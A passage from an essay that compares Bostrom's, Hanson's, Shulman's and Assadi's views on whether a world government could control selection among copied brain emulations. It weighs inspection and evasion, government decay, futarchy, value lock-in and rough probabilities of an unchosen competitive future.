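Joint teams offer some protection, because a would-be tyrant would have to corrupt or remove inspectors from several lineages that don't trust one another, but only as long as those lineages remain independent. Bostrom concedes that a singleton could raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. He treats which policies to support now as a separate question from his argument that only a singleton could control evolution.

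### Hanson's objections

Hanson thinks that controlling reproduction globally would take far more coordination than we can manage today. In his 1994 essay, he wrote that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, bans would only delay emulations until some country developed them. Even under a world government, people might make copies and hide them using cryptography. If politicians had to act, he preferred that they tax emulations and copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Bostrom also prefers taxes, but he wants them to change which minds multiply.

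Hanson thinks partial control may not solve the problem. Limits on copying select for people who can evade them, and if political power brings the right to reproduce, selection favours people who are good at getting and keeping power.

How true this is depends on how well inspectors do their job. If a secret lineage multiplies by g each month and inspectors find and delete a fraction d of its copies, it actually multiplies by

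g(1 − d).

A lineage that would double every month shrinks if inspectors find more than half of its copies. If they find 60 per cent, it loses a fifth of its members each month. But if a variant is better at hiding and inspectors find only 40 per cent of its copies, that variant grows by a fifth each month. A single copy of it that survived the early months could have a million descendants in a little over six years. Partial enforcement can work for a long time, but the lineages that eventually escape it will be those best at evading inspectors.

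Bostrom could reply that every hidden copy needs a machine and electricity. A government that monitored chip factories and power supplies could limit the growth of secret lineages without having to find every file. He also expects better surveillance and lie detection to make coordination easier, and notes that political units have tended to grow over history. A series of disasters might speed up that trend.

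Even under perfect enforcement, selection favours people who can win the government's support. Under a fixed rule, such as an equal quota of copies for every scanned person, officials would have few favours to give. Clans would then gain most by changing the rule, so a singleton would have to protect it from its own citizens. Shulman's officials would be hard to bribe or persuade over many years because they wouldn't remember earlier conversations, but someone would still have to choose the saved state.

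Hanson's remaining objection is that a world government might decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he observes that large software systems become tangled and hard to change until someone replaces them. Legal systems also grow more complex, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, much more than industries with very few. When a firm decays, a rival can take its customers, but a singleton by definition has no rival to replace it.

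These examples don't show that a world government must decay, and Hanson leaves the question open. He mentions that the emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified, which suggests that people can sometimes repair an old system from inside. He also wonders whether a world government could avoid decay by staying simple and modular.

Hanson worries most about a government that stops change altogether. In his Overcoming Bias post on evolved values, he writes that the only way to avoid descendants who mainly value reproduction is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. He thinks this would risk decay, would work only until our civilisation met aliens who had kept evolving, and isn't worth doing.

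Bostrom has a good answer to this, because his singleton need not stop change. He says it could have a minimal structure, allow new ways of life, and intervene only if some development threatened its constitution. Firms and clans inside it could keep competing under its taxes. But the institution that sets the taxes would still have no competitor, and officials who return to a saved state each week can't learn from their mistakes. Updating the saved state lets values change, but without updates the officials fall out of date.

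In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson worries about the opposite failure, a bad world government that lasts longer because it is competent. He has long promoted futarchy, a system in which people set measurable goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them, and he thinks it might be competent enough to run a whole world. With a suitable long-term goal, it might prevent civilisation from collapsing. But if its goal were to preserve itself while pleasing its residents, it might block every rival while humanity comfortably dwindled to extinction.

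### Chosen and unchosen futures

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad. Not every future with competition is evolutionary, because people may set up markets or elections on purpose.

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmland fed more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farmers usually won fights over land against hunter-gatherers, who had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change. But Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents, so nobody could choose for humanity.

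Competition could produce such a future in two ways. It could settle into a stable state that lasts indefinitely, especially if technology stops changing. It could also change what people value, so that even if someone later stops the competition, the people choosing a future would already have different aims. Emulations make the second possibility more pressing, because many rounds of copying could happen before countries agree on anything.

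In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson describes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid deviation, or competition in a stable universe could make the fittest values the most common. Preventing a world government would avoid only the first.

Assadi accepts that people today often do things that put them at a competitive disadvantage. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer. Like Hanson, he suggests that people may be free to act this way only as long as they stay rich and technology keeps changing quickly.

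He names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

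If each factor is one half, the result is 12.5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent with three equal factors, someone would have to give each safeguard at least a 78 per cent chance of existing if the earlier ones failed. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, but he concludes that it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future. He adds that anyone who expects a significant risk of extinction first should lower the figure.

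The 12.5 per cent is a true minimum only if uncontrolled competition always leads to a future that almost nobody would have chosen. If selection affects how people work but hardly changes their final aims, competition might still produce a future that many people would accept. Someone who gives that outcome a one-in-two chance should halve the figure. On the other hand, a safeguard may exist but not work. A world government, for example, could fall apart after a million years or never try to control selection.

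Assadi is cautious about what anyone should do. He measures how much people can help by how much an effort would reduce the risk. If competition has mostly shaped history, leaving little room for deliberate choice, that is also a reason to doubt that a deliberate effort would succeed. Because promoting a world government would increase the risk of tyranny, he suggests that encouraging cooperation between independent powers may be more promising.

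A later essay, *The choice transition*, is somewhat more hopeful about deliberate choice. It acknowledges that the modern world is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped for their descendants. But it argues that the barriers to choosing humanity's long-run path are now matters of degree, so better knowledge and coordination could gradually lower them.

Shulman expects that emulations would try to create a singleton if they could, but that competition might already have given them inhuman values by the time they succeeded. He suggests selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations for benevolence, so that any singleton they form stays closer to human values. This would require less coordination than governing the world, because only a few projects might be able to scan a brain at first. But each project would have to turn down some of its most productive candidates while its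 competitors were free to copy them.
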